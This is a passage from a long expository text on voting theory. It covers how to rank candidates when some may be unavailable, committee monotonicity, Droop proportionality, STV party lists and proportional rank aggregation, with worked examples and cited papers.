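| Follow C, T, B | 53.4 |

The best ranking, T, C, B, does worse than the recount only because it still picks T when B leaves, although 60 voters then prefer C. The ranking by plurality scores, T, B, C, is again worse than knowing only the winner. The Kemeny ranking, C, T, B, comes last of the five because only 26 voters rank C first when all the candidates are available.

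### From repeated plurality to Kemeny

The best ranking depends on p. For the hundred ballots, it is T, C, B when p is below 7/17 (about 0.41) and C, T, B when p is higher.

When p is very small, all the candidates are usually available, so the plurality winner should come first. Second place matters only if the winner is unavailable, and then all the others are probably still available, so it should go to the plurality winner among them. Repeating this gives the repeated-winner ranking under plurality, unless there are ties.

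When p is close to 1, at most one candidate is usually available. When there is a choice to make, it is almost always between two candidates, and every pair is equally likely. The best ranking is then a Kemeny ranking, which goes against the fewest pairwise votes. Baldiga and Green (2013), in *Assent-maximizing social choice*, define a separate rule for each probability distribution over the available sets, and their rule is Kemeny's when the group knows in advance that it will choose from a pair.

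This is a rather odd argument for Kemeny's rule, since few hiring committees expect to lose nearly all their candidates. Lu and Boutilier's theorem guarantees that the best ranking is a Kemeny ranking only when p is above a limit that depends on the numbers of voters and candidates. For 100 voters and three candidates, the limit is about 99.8%, although on the ballots for T, C and B any p above 41% is enough.

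At low values of p, the Kemeny ranking can leave almost twice as many voters dissatisfied as the best ranking. Suppose 19 voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d; ten rank them c, b, a, d; and ten rank them d, b, a, c. Candidate b beats a by 20 to 19 and beats c and d easily, so the Kemeny ranking is b, a, c, d. If all the candidates are available, this ranking picks b and leaves all 39 voters dissatisfied, while picking a would leave only 20 dissatisfied. But b is every voter's second choice, and many groups would be happy with that, so the example is at least as much a criticism of the measure of dissatisfaction as of the Kemeny ranking.

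Such cases also seem unusual. Lu and Boutilier generated random elections with four to nine candidates and p = 0.3, and the Kemeny ranking left on average between 0.6% and 3.1% more voters dissatisfied than the best ranking. With eight candidates and 40 voters, the excess was 4.8% at p = 0.05 and only 0.04% at p = 0.9. A simple procedure did better than the Kemeny ranking at low p. It fills the places from the top. If a candidate has at least half of the remaining first places, that candidate goes next. Otherwise, the procedure chooses the candidate who would cause the least expected dissatisfaction in that place. At p = 0.3 it came within 0.1% of the best ranking on average.

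### Does a candidate get better when somebody else leaves?

A voter who gets their second choice is probably happier than one who gets their last. In *Preference Aggregation in the Generalised Unavailable Candidate Model*, Grivet Sébert, Maudet and colleagues (2021) therefore attach a disutility to each place on a ballot. For example, a first place could have a disutility of 0, a second place 1 and a third place 2. A voter's dissatisfaction is the disutility of the candidate the group picks minus that of the voter's favourite among those available.

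When these numbers are applied after a withdrawal, the remaining candidates can either keep their places on the original ballot or move up to fill the gaps.

If candidates keep their original places in the voters' rankings when others withdraw, each has a fixed total disutility, and the best choice from any available set is the candidate with the lowest total. Ranking the candidates by their totals therefore gives the best choice from every set, whatever the chances of withdrawal, so a recount has no advantage. With disutilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on, this is the Borda ranking. Any other positional scoring rule is best for some other disutilities.

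If the candidates move up, the best ranking again depends on the chances of withdrawal. It is a Kemeny ranking when all voters have the same disutilities, these don't rise too steeply, and p is close enough to 1.

Grivet Sébert and colleagues show the difference with 11 voters, of whom four rank the candidates a, b, c and seven rank them c, a, b. They assign disutilities of 0, 1 and 2 to first, second and third place, and make every set of available candidates equally likely. If candidates keep their original places when others are unavailable, the total disutility is 7 for a, 8 for c and 18 for b, so the best ranking is a, c, b. If they move up to fill the gaps, the best ranking is c, a, b. When b is unavailable, c moves up from third place to second for the four voters who prefer a, so their disutility from c falls from 2 to 1.

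Grivet Sébert and colleagues leave open which version is more relevant. They suggest that the second one captures regret, since voters may mind more if the group passes over several available people they preferred. For a job, though, the first version seems closer to the truth, because somebody else turning down the offer doesn't make a new colleague any better at the work.

The choice also affects whether a group that uses the Borda count should recount after a withdrawal. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, Paul finishes ahead of Peter, but Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 if Jack withdraws. If the original places measured how much voters liked each candidate, Jack's withdrawal doesn't change how much they like Peter or Paul, and the group should keep Paul first.

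The assumption of equal steps between places can be derived from an assumption about voters' utilities. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues prove in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that if these utilities come from a uniform distribution over an interval, the Borda count maximises the expected total utility of the winner. Sorted draws from a uniform distribution are evenly spaced on average, so each step down a ballot lowers expected utility by the same amount. The original Borda totals are therefore also the right guide to choosing a replacement, as long as a candidate's chance of leaving is unrelated to how much voters like them. This result does not help a group whose members see two excellent candidates and eight hopeless ones, because the steps between places are then unequal.

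### What can a ranking lose when nobody knows the utilities?

Boutilier and colleagues measure how much a method of choosing a single winner might lose in the worst case, without any assumption about how voters' utilities are distributed. They do assume that each voter's utilities for the m candidates add up to 1, and that the group sees only the rankings. A method's distortion is the total utility of the best candidate divided by the total utility of the candidate the method picks, for the least favourable utilities that fit the ballots. If the method uses chance, the denominator is the expected total utility of its pick.

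Some loss is inevitable. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and ten of them are each the favourite of a tenth of the voters. The voters in one of these ten groups care only about their favourite, while everyone else is indifferent between all 100. It is impossible to tell from the ballots which group it is, so even the best lottery may have only a one-in-ten chance of picking that group's favourite. That candidate's total utility is more than five times the average from such a lottery. In general, the best possible distortion grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of candidates, and Boutilier and colleagues construct a randomised method that almost matches this.

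For a ranking, it isn't obvious what a voter's utility should be. In Benade, Procaccia and Qiao (2019), in *Low-Distortion Social Welfare Functions*, it depends on how many candidates from the top of the list the group will end up with. If uᵢ gives voter i's utility for any set of candidates, the utility of a ranking τ is

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × uᵢ(the first j candidates in τ),

where the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each voter. In their example, a department ranks applicants for faculty jobs, and wᵢⱼ is the probability that voter i attaches to there being j posts. The utility of two sets together can't exceed the sum of their separate utilities, so a second specialist in the same field may add little.

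The same formula covers replacements for an unavailable winner. If utilities add up, one can choose the weights so that the candidate in place j counts pʲ⁻¹ times as much as they would in first place. A group going down the list until it finds someone available would use the places in these proportions.

The distortion of a method that ranks is the total utility of the best ranking divided by the expected total utility of the ranking it produces, in the worst case over both the hidden utilities and the hidden weights. Benade and colleagues prove that the best possible distortion lies between

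a constant × √m and a constant × √m × (ln m)^(3/2).

The lower bound comes from the problem of choosing a winner, since all the weight might be on first place. The upper bound comes from a method that returns a random ranking half the time. Otherwise, it sorts the candidates by a score in which a first place earns 1 point, a second place ½, a third place ⅓ and so on, then shuffles a block of candidates at the top. Each place earns the most that a voter could value a candidate ranked there. For example, a voter's third-place candidate can be worth at most ⅓, because the two above are worth at least as much and the total is 1.

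Nobody would want to use this method, but the best method does at least as well. So, apart from a logarithmic factor, the worst-case loss grows no faster for a full ranking than for a winner. This bound is informative only for long lists. For 20 candidates, √m × (ln m)^(3/2) is about 23 even before multiplying by the constant, while a random ranking guarantees a distortion of at most 20.

Familiar methods do much better in typical cases. In simulations with ten voters and up to 30 candidates, the Borda and Kemeny rankings came within 1% of the highest possible total utility on average. But the simulated voters' utilities for each candidate varied around a common quality, so the voters probably agreed more than members of two opposing camps would.

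### Shortlists and vacancies

Lu and Boutilier's main example is a hiring committee that offers the job to the first person on its list and moves down the list after each refusal. With a ranking, the committee doesn't have to meet again after each refusal, which matters if the other applicants might accept jobs elsewhere in the meantime. But *Multiwinner Voting with Possibly Unavailable Candidates* shows that when there are several places to fill, the best person to invite next can depend on who has already accepted.

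Sometimes a ranking is compulsory. The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new doctors to American hospitals, requires each hospital to rank applicants, and an algorithm combines these rankings with the applicants' rankings of hospitals. A hospital committee might prefer a policy that no ranking can express, such as choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x. But it can't submit such a policy, and it can't recount its members' votes while the algorithm is running.

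An elected body usually has more time to replace a member. Where voters choose between party lists, the seat often goes to the next person on the departing member's list. Tasmania's voters rank individual candidates for its House of Assembly. To fill a vacancy, the state takes the ballots that elected the departing member and counts their next preferences among the candidates from the original election who are still willing to serve.

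A recount can be better than promoting the runner-up, as the hundred ballots show. T wins the instant runoff with 53 ballots, 40 of them T's own and 13 transferred from C. If T later resigns, promoting the runner-up gives the seat to B, the candidate of the opposing camp. A Tasmanian-style recount of the 53 ballots that elected T gives it to C unanimously, because C is the next available choice on all of them.

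A recount needs ballots that record more than each voter's first choice. If each voter had marked only one name, the officials would not know which of the other two candidates T's 40 supporters preferred. They would have 34 votes for B and 26 for C, and would give the seat to B.

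## Do the first few candidates in a ranking make a good committee?

A group with k seats to fill can rank the candidates and elect the first k. This works well if the seats should go to the best individuals, but less well if the committee is supposed to represent different groups of voters.

Let f(P, k) be the committee that a rule elects from the profile P when there are k seats. The rule is committee-monotone if adding a seat never unseats anyone:

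f(P, k) ⊆ f(P, k + 1) for every profile P and every k smaller than the number of candidates.

Electing the first k candidates in a ranking is always committee-monotone, because the first four include the first three. Conversely, any committee-monotone rule that always names a single committee produces a ranking, because each new seat adds exactly one candidate. The candidate who wins the only seat goes first, the one who joins when there are two seats goes second, and so on. The first k candidates in this ranking are then the committee of size k. Grossi states this as a theorem that also allows for ties, in which case several rankings may be needed.

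The ranking has to be the same for every committee size k. Under bloc voting, voters vote for as many candidates as there are seats, and the k candidates with the most votes win. Grossi lists bloc voting among the rules that elect the first k candidates from a ranking, but bloc voting counts only first places when there is one seat, and first and second places when there are two. The ranking can therefore change with the number of seats, so bloc voting isn't committee-monotone.

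Committee monotonicity is most useful when nobody knows in advance how many winners there will be. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, give the example of a lecturer who lets students vote on the topics for a course. The lecturer expects to cover six topics but may have time for eight, and would not want to drop any of the first six if there is time for more. The property matters much less for a parliament with a fixed number of seats.

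### What is the committee for?

Grossi distinguishes three aims. A panel shortlisting job applicants wants the best individual candidates. An airline choosing films for its flights wants a diverse set, so that every passenger finds something to watch. Voters electing a parliament usually want each group to have seats in proportion to its size.

On the hundred ballots for T, C and B, these aims lead to different pairs. Both the Borda count and Kemeny's rule rank the candidates C, T, B, so taking the first two gives C and T. If the candidates have applied for a job and the panel can interview two of them, this pair seems right, since B loses to both others.

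The Chamberlin–Courant rule is designed for diversity. It treats each voter's favorite committee member as that voter's representative. For each possible committee, it adds up the Borda points that voters give their own representatives, and it elects the committee with the highest total.

| Committee | Total points for representatives |
|---|---|
| T and B | 40 × 2 + 34 × 2 + 26 × 1 = 174 |
| C and T | 26 × 2 + 40 × 2 + 34 × 1 = 166 |
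| C and B | 26 × 2 + 34 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 160 |

With one seat, the rule is the same as the Borda count and elects C. With two seats, it elects T and B, leaving out only C. This can be reasonable, because a single representative should probably be a compromise, while two representatives can each speak for one side. Aziz and colleagues trace the point to Duncan Black, who considered voters spread along a line from left to right. The natural choice for one seat is then the candidate in the middle, and for two seats it is a moderate from each side.

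The Chamberlin–Courant rule becomes committee-monotone if members are added one at a time, each time choosing the candidate who raises the total most. On the hundred ballots, this "greedy" version chooses C and then T, which gives 166 points. The best pair gives 174, but it doesn't include C, and the greedy version can't remove a member it has already chosen. Its total is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible.

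Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*, point out that a candidate's value may depend on who else is on the committee. A ranking of individuals can't express this. Voters could rank whole committees instead, but there are 20 possible committees even with six candidates and three seats, and more than two million with 30 candidates and seven seats.

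### Droop proportionality

Suppose there are n voters and k seats, and every voter in some group ranks all the candidates in a set S above everyone else. The members of the group may disagree about the order within S. Droop proportionality requires that

- if the group has more than ℓ × n/(k + 1) members, the committee contains at least ℓ candidates from S, or all of S if S has fewer than ℓ members.

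With 100 voters and three seats, n/(k + 1) is 25. A group of more than 25 voters is entitled to one seat, a group of more than 50 to two, and a group of more than 75 to all three. Four separate groups can't each have more than 25 of the 100 voters, so the guaranteed seats never exceed the three available. With one seat, the threshold is half the voters, as in an ordinary majority vote. The philosopher Michael Dummett proposed this kind of guarantee in 1984, and the threshold is named after the nineteenth-century English lawyer Henry Richmond Droop.

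To test a ranking as a way of filling three seats, suppose 60 voters rank the candidates A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, and 40 rank them B1, B2, B3, A1, A2, A3. The 60 voters are entitled to two seats and the 40 to one. All 60 put A1 and A2 above everyone else, so those two must be elected. B1 must be elected too, because all 40 of the other voters rank B1 first. If the split is 80 to 20 instead, the larger group is entitled to all three seats.

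| | 60 to 40 | 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Droop proportionality requires | A1, A2, B1 | A1, A2, A3 |
| First three under Kemeny | A1, A2, A3 | A1, A2, A3 |
| First three under Borda | A1, B1, A2 | A1, A2, B1 |
| Borda points of A1, A2, A3 | 380, 280, 180 | 440, 340, 240 |
| Borda points of B1, B2, B3 | 320, 220, 120 | 260, 160, 60 |

The Kemeny ranking is the ranking of the larger group, since that group wins every pairwise vote. It would give the A group all three seats even with a split of 51 to 49.

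The Borda count does better at 60 to 40. But at 80 to 20 it still gives B1 a seat, because the A voters give B1 two points each and the B voters give A3 none. If p is the share of A voters, A3 gets 3p points per voter and B1 gets 2p + 5(1 − p), so A3 overtakes B1 only when p is greater than 5/6. The B group keeps a seat until its share falls to a sixth, although it stops being entitled to one at a quarter.

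Whether this is unfair depends on the threshold. In exact proportion, 20% of the voters would get 0.6 of the three seats, which is closer to one seat than to none. Aziz and colleagues also define a weaker guarantee based on the Hare quota, n/k, which gives ℓ seats to a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters. By that standard, 80 voters are entitled to only two of the three seats, so Borda's committee is acceptable.

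A more serious problem is that extra candidates can change the result, as they can when the Borda count picks a single winner. Suppose the split is again 60 to 40, but the A group nominates three more candidates, A4, A5 and A6, and every voter ranks them directly below A3. With nine candidates, A3 gets 60 × 6 + 40 × 3 = 480 points and B1 gets 60 × 2 + 40 × 8 = 440. The first three are now A1, A2 and A3, so the B group loses its seat to the A group.

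The single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland and Malta use to elect their national legislatures, satisfies Droop proportionality. It works like instant runoff, except that a candidate wins a seat on reaching a quota, and any ballots beyond the quota pass to the next choice. The quota is the smallest whole number above n/(k + 1), so with 100 voters and three seats it is 26. At 80 to 20, A1 keeps 26 ballots and passes 54 to A2, who keeps 26 and passes 28 to A3, so all three win seats. At 60 to 40, only eight ballots reach A3, and B1 wins the other seat with 40.

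### When an extra seat costs someone their place

STV achieves this by changing the quota with the number of seats, and as a result it isn't committee-monotone. Three candidates are enough to show the problem:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | a | b | c |
| 28 | c | b | a |
| 27 | b | c | a |

Candidate c wins if there is one seat but loses if there are two. With one seat, b is eliminated first, and c then beats a by 55 to 45. With two seats, the quota is 34, so a is elected immediately. The 11 ballots a has above the quota go to b, who then has 38 and takes the other seat.

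| Rule | One seat | Two seats |
|---|---|---|
| Most first places | a | a, c |
| Highest Borda scores | b | b, a |
| First in the Kemeny ranking | b | b, c |
| STV | c | a, b |
| Bloc voting | a | b, c |
| Chamberlin–Courant | b | a, c |

The first three rules elect the first k candidates in a fixed ranking, so whoever wins when there is one seat also wins when there are more. Under each of the other three, the candidate who wins when there is one seat is the only one not elected when there are two. These voters' preferences are single-peaked, with b in the middle, so the problem can occur even in a simple left–right electorate.

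Staring (1986) gave an example of bloc voting in which the winners for two seats, for three seats and for four seats are three entirely different sets of people. He also found what later writers call the leaving member paradox. As Kamwa and Merlin describe it, when an elected member leaves and the same ballots are counted again without that person, some or even all of the other members can lose their seats.

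These examples are extreme, but milder ones are not necessarily rare. Mitchell and Trumbull (1992), in *Frequency of Paradox in a Common n-Winner Voting Scheme*, simulated bloc elections and found that adding a seat can be quite likely to make a winner lose their place. The likelihood depended heavily on how similar the voters' preferences were. Real cases have also occurred under STV. According to *Paradoxical oddities in two multiwinner elections from Scotland*, the most extreme on record is from the 2017 council election in the Buckie ward of Moray.

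A similar problem once arose in dividing seats among the American states. In 1880, the chief clerk of the census office noticed that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 members but only seven in a House of 300. This is awkward if the size of the body is still undecided, because whoever sets the number of seats can influence who gets them.

In proportional elections, the best single winner may not belong on a proportional committee, whatever the rule. With two seats and the hundred ballots for T, C and B, a group of more than 33⅓ voters earns a seat. T has 40 first places and B has 34, so T and B are the only proportional pair. But C is the Condorcet winner and seems the best choice for a single seat. A rule that elects C alone must therefore drop C to elect a proportional pair. A committee-monotone rule can still be proportional at every size, but it has to start with T or B.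 Aziz and colleagues make the same argument with a three-seat example, in which the only proportional committee again excludes the compromise candidate.

### Condorcet committees

The conflict is different if the aim is to choose the individually strongest candidates. A Condorcet committee is a set of k candidates in which every member beats every non-member by pairwise majority. William Gehrlein proposed electing such a committee whenever one exists. According to *On stable rules for selecting committees*, in his simulations a two-member Condorcet committee existed in 73.6% of elections with four candidates, but a three-member one existed in only 35% of elections with seven.

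Condorcet committees of different sizes are always nested. Suppose x belonged to the smaller committee but not to the larger one. The larger committee would then have some member y who wasn't in the smaller one. Each member of a Condorcet committee beats every candidate outside it, so x would have to beat y and y would have to beat x, which is impossible. The Kemeny ranking always puts such a committee on top, so its first k candidates are the Condorcet committee of size k if there is one.

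This does not contradict a theorem by Salvador Barberà and Danilo Coelho, reproduced by Grossi, that no committee-monotone rule always elects a Condorcet committee when one exists, because their definition also allows members to tie with non-members. In the example that proves the theorem, the only such committees are a for one seat, a and b for two, and c, d and e for three. This is possible only if a and b both tie with each of c, d and e. With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, there are no ties, so the conflict does not arise.

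Often there is no Condorcet committee of the required size, and a natural response is to elect the set that comes closest to being one. Ratliff (2003), in *Some startling inconsistencies when electing committees*, studied two ways of doing this, one adapted from a proposal by Lewis Carroll and the other from Kemeny's rule. Under both, the committees for different numbers of seats can be disjoint or overlap in any way. Apart from two very restrictive cases, the members of the committee chosen by the Kemeny-based method can appear anywhere in the Kemeny ranking.

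One simple measure of closeness shows how this can happen. For each committee, add up the margins by which non-members beat members, and elect the committee with the smallest total. Suppose a hundred voters produce these majorities:

- x and y each beat w by 52 to 48
- z beats x by 55 to 45
- x beats y by 60 to 40
- w and y each beat z by 60 to 40

For one seat, w is closest, with two narrow defeats totalling 8 votes, compared with totals of 10, 20 and 40 for x, y and z. For two seats, x and y are closest. The large defeat of y by x no longer counts because both are members, leaving only z's 10-vote win over x. The best pair that includes w is w and x, with a total of 14. So the best single candidate isn't part of the best pair, and w comes only third in the Kemeny ranking, which is x, y, w, z.

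This measure has a drawback for a group that only wants the strongest individuals. A candidate y rates better under it when the committee also includes the candidate who beats y most heavily, though that doesn't make y any stronger. Such a group would seem to do better by taking the first k candidates from a ranking, even if the result is further from being a Condorcet committee.

### Councils and boards elected from one ranking

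Some organisations have filled several seats from a single pairwise ranking. Gentoo, a volunteer-maintained Linux distribution, uses Schulze's method to elect the seven members of its council. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used it to fill three board seats in 2009 and again in 2011.

Like Kemeny's rule, Schulze's method lets a united majority take every seat. If Gentoo's developers split 60 to 40 into two camps, and each camp had seven candidates whom its members all ranked in the same order, the larger camp would fill the whole council. Droop proportionality would give it four seats and the smaller camp three. How much this matters depends on whether the developers vote in camps. If they mostly agree on what makes a good council member, the first seven names are a reasonable choice.

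Wikimedia has since changed its voting method twice. From 2013, voters marked each candidate with support, opposition or neither, and the candidates with the highest ratio of support to opposition won. This didn't protect minorities any better. If 60% of voters support all the A candidates and oppose all the B candidates, and the other 40% do the reverse, the A candidates still take all the seats. In 2021 Wikimedia adopted STV, which guarantees 40% of the voters one of three seats if they rank the same candidates on top. But the change gave up the guarantee that anyone who won one of three seats would also have won one of four.

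## Can one ranking represent voters proportionally at every length?

Sometimes a group has to rank candidates before it knows how many places there will be. In many countries, a party enters an election with an ordered list, and if it wins four seats, the first four people on the list take them. The list therefore has to be fair whether the party wins one seat or ten.

Such a list exists in the example where 60 voters prefer the A candidates and 40 prefer the B candidates. Under Droop proportionality, A1 wins if there is one seat, A1 and B1 win if there are two, and A1, B1 and A2 win if there are three. Each committee contains the one before, so the order A1, B1, A2 is proportional at all three lengths. A3 and B2 can follow in either order.

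A ranking can be called proportional if its first k candidates form a proportional committee for every k. The term can also mean that each group of voters agrees with the final ranking on a fair share of the pairs of candidates. These two requirements can conflict, even in this small example.

### Fair shares of the first k places

*Proportional Rankings* (Skowron, Lackner and colleagues, 2016) applies the first meaning to approval ballots, on which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose half the people who search for "Armstrong" want pages about Neil, 30% want Lance and 20% want Louis, and there are 100 pages about each. Sorting the pages by number of approvals puts all the Neil pages first, so the other half of the users find nothing they want in the first 100 results.

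If a group makes up a share α of the voters, and all its members approve of the same λ candidates, its fair claim on the first k places is

min(⌊αk⌋, λ),

where ⌊αk⌋ is αk rounded down. A quarter of the voters with three candidates in common can claim one of the first four places, two of the first eight and three of the first twelve. A ranking meets the claim if the group's members approve, on average, of at least that many of the first k candidates.

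For some profiles, no ranking meets every claim. Suppose six voters approve of {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {b, c}, {c} and {a, c}. Some candidate has to come last, and since the profile is symmetric, we can assume it is c. The three voters who approve of c are half the electorate, so they can claim an average of one approved candidate each in the first two places. Two of them approve of one of a and b, and the third approves of neither, so their average is two thirds. Deciding whether any ranking meets all the claims is NP-hard.

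A practical approach is to build the ranking from the top and reduce a ballot's weight whenever a candidate it approves gets a place. Under sequential proportional approval voting, a ballot with s approved candidates already in the ranking counts 1/(s + 1). The first ten results for "Armstrong" are then five Neil pages, three Lance and two Louis. Halving the weight each time instead gives four, three and three. Halving suits short lists better than long ones because the groups' shares drift towards equality, and after 100 places each Armstrong has about a third of them.

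The simulations of Skowron and colleagues fit this. When they scattered voters and candidates around three centres on a map, some group's claim went unmet in 17% of profiles under halving, 40% under sequential proportional approval voting and 80% under sorting by approvals. When the voters formed two blocs, each with identical ballots, the figures were 12%, zero and 83%. Under halving and sequential proportional approval voting, every group always got at least half its claim.

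*A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) extends the test to projects with different costs. Each initial segment of the ranking then has to be a fair way to spend a budget equal to the total cost of its projects.

### Ordering a party list with STV

With ranked ballots, one ranking can always satisfy Droop proportionality for every group at every length. Droop proportionality is a weaker requirement because it protects only voters who rank the same set of candidates above everyone else.

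Suppose 100 party members vote on the order of their list:

| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 |
| 20 | A2, A3, A1, B1, B2, B3 |
| 10 | A3, A2, A1, B1, B2, B3 |
| 45 | B1, B2, B3, A1, A2, A3 |

A party could run the single transferable vote (STV) for the number of seats it hopes to win and list the winners in the order of their election, but the list may represent its members poorly if it wins fewer seats. With four seats the quota is 21. B1 has 45 first-choice ballots and A1 has 25, so both are elected in the first count, and B1 heads the list because it has more. If the party then wins only one seat, B1 takes it, although 55 of the 100 members prefer all three A candidates to B1.

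Green parties have ordered their lists with forms of STV, and Joe Otten and Colin Rosenstiel discussed ways of doing so in the journal *Voting matters*. One can build such a list from either end. To build it from the bottom, run STV with one seat fewer than there are candidates, give the loser the last place, strike the loser from the ballots and repeat:

| Seats | Loser | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|
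| 5 | B3 | 6 |
| 4 | A3 | 5 |
| 3 | B2 | 4 |
| 2 | A2 | 3 |
| 1 | B1 | 2 |

A1 is left and goes first, so the list is A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3.

Aziz and colleagues prove that this "reverse-sequential" procedure turns any Droop-proportional committee rule for strict rankings into a ranking that is Droop-proportional at every length. Suppose a group is large enough to claim ℓ members of its favourite set S when there are k seats. While more than ℓ members of S remain, losing one does no harm. Once exactly ℓ remain, the next count has some number of seats t − 1, with t at least k + 1. The group has more than ℓ × n/(k + 1) voters, and therefore more than ℓ × n/t. That is enough to secure all ℓ remaining members in this count, and the same holds in every later count down to k seats. (If S had fewer than ℓ members to begin with, the argument protects all of them.)

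The party can also build the list from the top by running STV for one seat, then for two, and so on. Each time, it gives the next place to the first new candidate elected, and it never eliminates anyone who already has a place. Here this gives A2, B1, A1. The theorem doesn't cover this version, though these three places are proportional at every length. The other method puts A1 first instead of A2, and proportionality doesn't determine which of them should lead.

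### The Solid Coalition Refinement rule

Working from the bottom is wasteful if most readers care only about the first few names. Aziz and colleagues therefore designed a second method, the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which fills the places from the top. It borrows from the D'Hondt method of sharing seats among parties, which gives each seat to the party with the highest value of

votes / (seats already won + 1).

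The rule treats every set of candidates as a party. Its votes are the voters who rank that whole set above everyone else, and its seats are its members who already have a place. To fill the next place:

1. Among the sets with at least one member still unplaced, find the one with the highest value.
2. If it has several unplaced members, look only at smaller sets inside it and again take the one with the highest value.
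3. Continue until the set has one unplaced member, who gets the place.

| Place | Strongest set | Smaller sets inside it | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, A2, A3: 55 | A2, A3: 30, then A2: 20 | A2 |
| 2 | B1: 45 | None needed | B1 |
| 3 | A1, A2, A3: 55/2 = 27.5 | A1: 25 | A1 |
| 4 | B1, B2: 45/2 = 22.5 | None needed | B2 |
| 5 | A1, A2, A3: 55/3 ≈ 18.3 | None needed | A3 |

Where several sets tie, they lead to the same candidate, as when B1 alone ties with B1 and B2 together for second place. A1 has 25 first places and A2 has 20, but A2 goes first because 30 members rank A2 and A3 above A1.

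The Solid Coalition Refinement rule is fast to compute for strict rankings. It also has no quota, which helps when voters may leave candidates off their ballots. Under STV, removing ballots that list none of the winners lowers the quota, which can change who wins. Graham-Squire and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that every Droop-proportional rule has this defect, but the Solid Coalition Refinement rule is a counterexample.

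### When a group almost agrees

Droop proportionality can guarantee a group of voters fewer seats when they disagree about a single candidate. Suppose there are seven seats, and 60 of 100 voters rank A1, A2, A3 and A4 above everyone except x, whom 30 of them put first and the other 30 put last. If all 60 had put x last, they could claim four seats for the A candidates. Because they are split over x, neither the four A candidates nor those four plus x are on top of all 60 ballots. Each half can then claim only two seats, and the same two A candidates can satisfy both claims.

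*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee, under which a group loses at most one seat for each outside candidate whom some member ranks above part of the favoured set. For the 60, x is the only such candidate, so they are still guaranteed three seats. No smaller penalty is possible in general. If k + 1 voters rank k + 1 candidates in a cycle, like Condorcet's three voters, every committee of k omits one candidate from some set that a smaller penalty would require it to include in full. A ranking built from the bottom up with STV meets the stronger guarantee at every length.

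### Where proportional lists run out

Other reasonable conditions are too strong for any single ranking to satisfy at every length. Markus Brill and Jannik Peters proposed one that applies for every r. If at least n/k voters all rank the same candidate among their first r, then at least one of the k seats must go to a candidate whom at least one of those voters ranks in their first r.

Aziz and colleagues show that one ranking can't always represent voters proportionally at every length. Suppose four groups of 25 voters have different first choices, c₁ to c₄, but all put d second. With two seats, d must win one. Otherwise at least two of the groups, or 50 voters, would have neither their first nor their second choice, although they have d in common. With four seats, each group is entitled to its first choice, which leaves no room for d. But any ranking with d in its top two also has d in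 its top four.

Micha and Kizilkaya propose a weaker condition that compares the first r places of the result only with the voters' own first r candidates. Some ranking always satisfies it at every length, but the condition can conflict with Droop proportionality.

Requiring Droop proportionality at every length hurts compromise candidates most. On the hundred ballots, T and B are the only proportional pair, so C, the Condorcet winner, has to come last.

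### Sharing out pairs instead of places

The second meaning suits cases where the whole order matters. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) gives the example of a hotel-sorting website where a user might want price to count for 60%, reviews for 30% and location for 10%. Kemeny's rule would sort the hotels by price alone, since price has more than half the weight.

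John Kemeny proposed an alternative in 1959, alongside the rule that now has his name. The Squared Kemeny rule chooses the ranking R that minimises

Σ w(≻) × Δ(≻, R)²,

where w(≻) is the share of the weight on the ranking ≻ and Δ is swap distance. Squaring turns a kind of median into a kind of average. Suppose two rankings disagree on d pairs, and the first has weight α. A compromise between them at distance x from the first is at distance d − x from the second, and

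αx² + (1 − α)(d − x)²

is smallest when x = (1 − α)d. The first ranking therefore gets its way on a share α of the disputed pairs, apart from rounding. Lederer and colleagues tried this on six hotels in New Haven, whose rankings by price and by user score disagreed on ten pairs. Each time they moved ten percentage points of weight from price to score, one more pair changed places. They prove that Squared Kemeny is the only rule that divides disputed pairs in this way and also satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and continuity.

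The 60–40 example shows how far this is from proportional committees. The two camps disagree on nine pairs, each made up of an A and a B. The larger camp's share is 5.4, so it should win five of them and the smaller camp four. Three rankings do this, and they tie:

| Ranking | Where Droop proportionality fails |
|---|---|
| B1, A1, A2, B2, A3, B3 | The 60 voters don't get first place |
| A1, B1, B2, A2, A3, B3 | They get only one of the first three places |
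| A1, B1, A2, B2, B3, A3 | They get only two of the first five places |

So in this case no ranking chosen by Squared Kemeny is proportional at every length.

The rule is also NP-hard to compute, even with four input rankings, and it lacks betweenness strategyproofness, the modest protection against dishonest voting that Kemeny's rule offers.

### A fair number of pairs for every ranking

Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, states the aim as an axiom. If a fraction α of the voters submit the same ranking, the result must agree with it on at least

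⌊α × m(m − 1)/2⌋

of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Squared Kemeny satisfies this when there are only two different rankings, but it can fail with four:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10% | a, b, c, d, e |
| 30% | a, e, d, c, b |
| 30% | b, e, d, c, a |
| 30% | c, d, e, b, a |

The 10% of voters who rank the candidates a, b, c, d, e are entitled to an outcome that agrees with them on one of the ten pairs. Squared Kemeny returns e, d, c, b, a, the reverse of their ranking, so it agrees with them on none. The failure gets worse as candidates are added. With 50 candidates, voters who share a ranking can be entitled to agreement on ten pairs and still get none.

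Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule does satisfy the axiom. It starts with a budget of one unit for each pair of candidates and divides it equally among the voters. In each round, the candidate with the highest Borda score, weighted by the voters' remaining budgets, takes the next place. The rule then deducts one unit from the voters' budgets for each candidate still unplaced. It splits this deduction in proportion to what each voter contributed to the winner's score, and a voter with less than their share left loses whatever remains.

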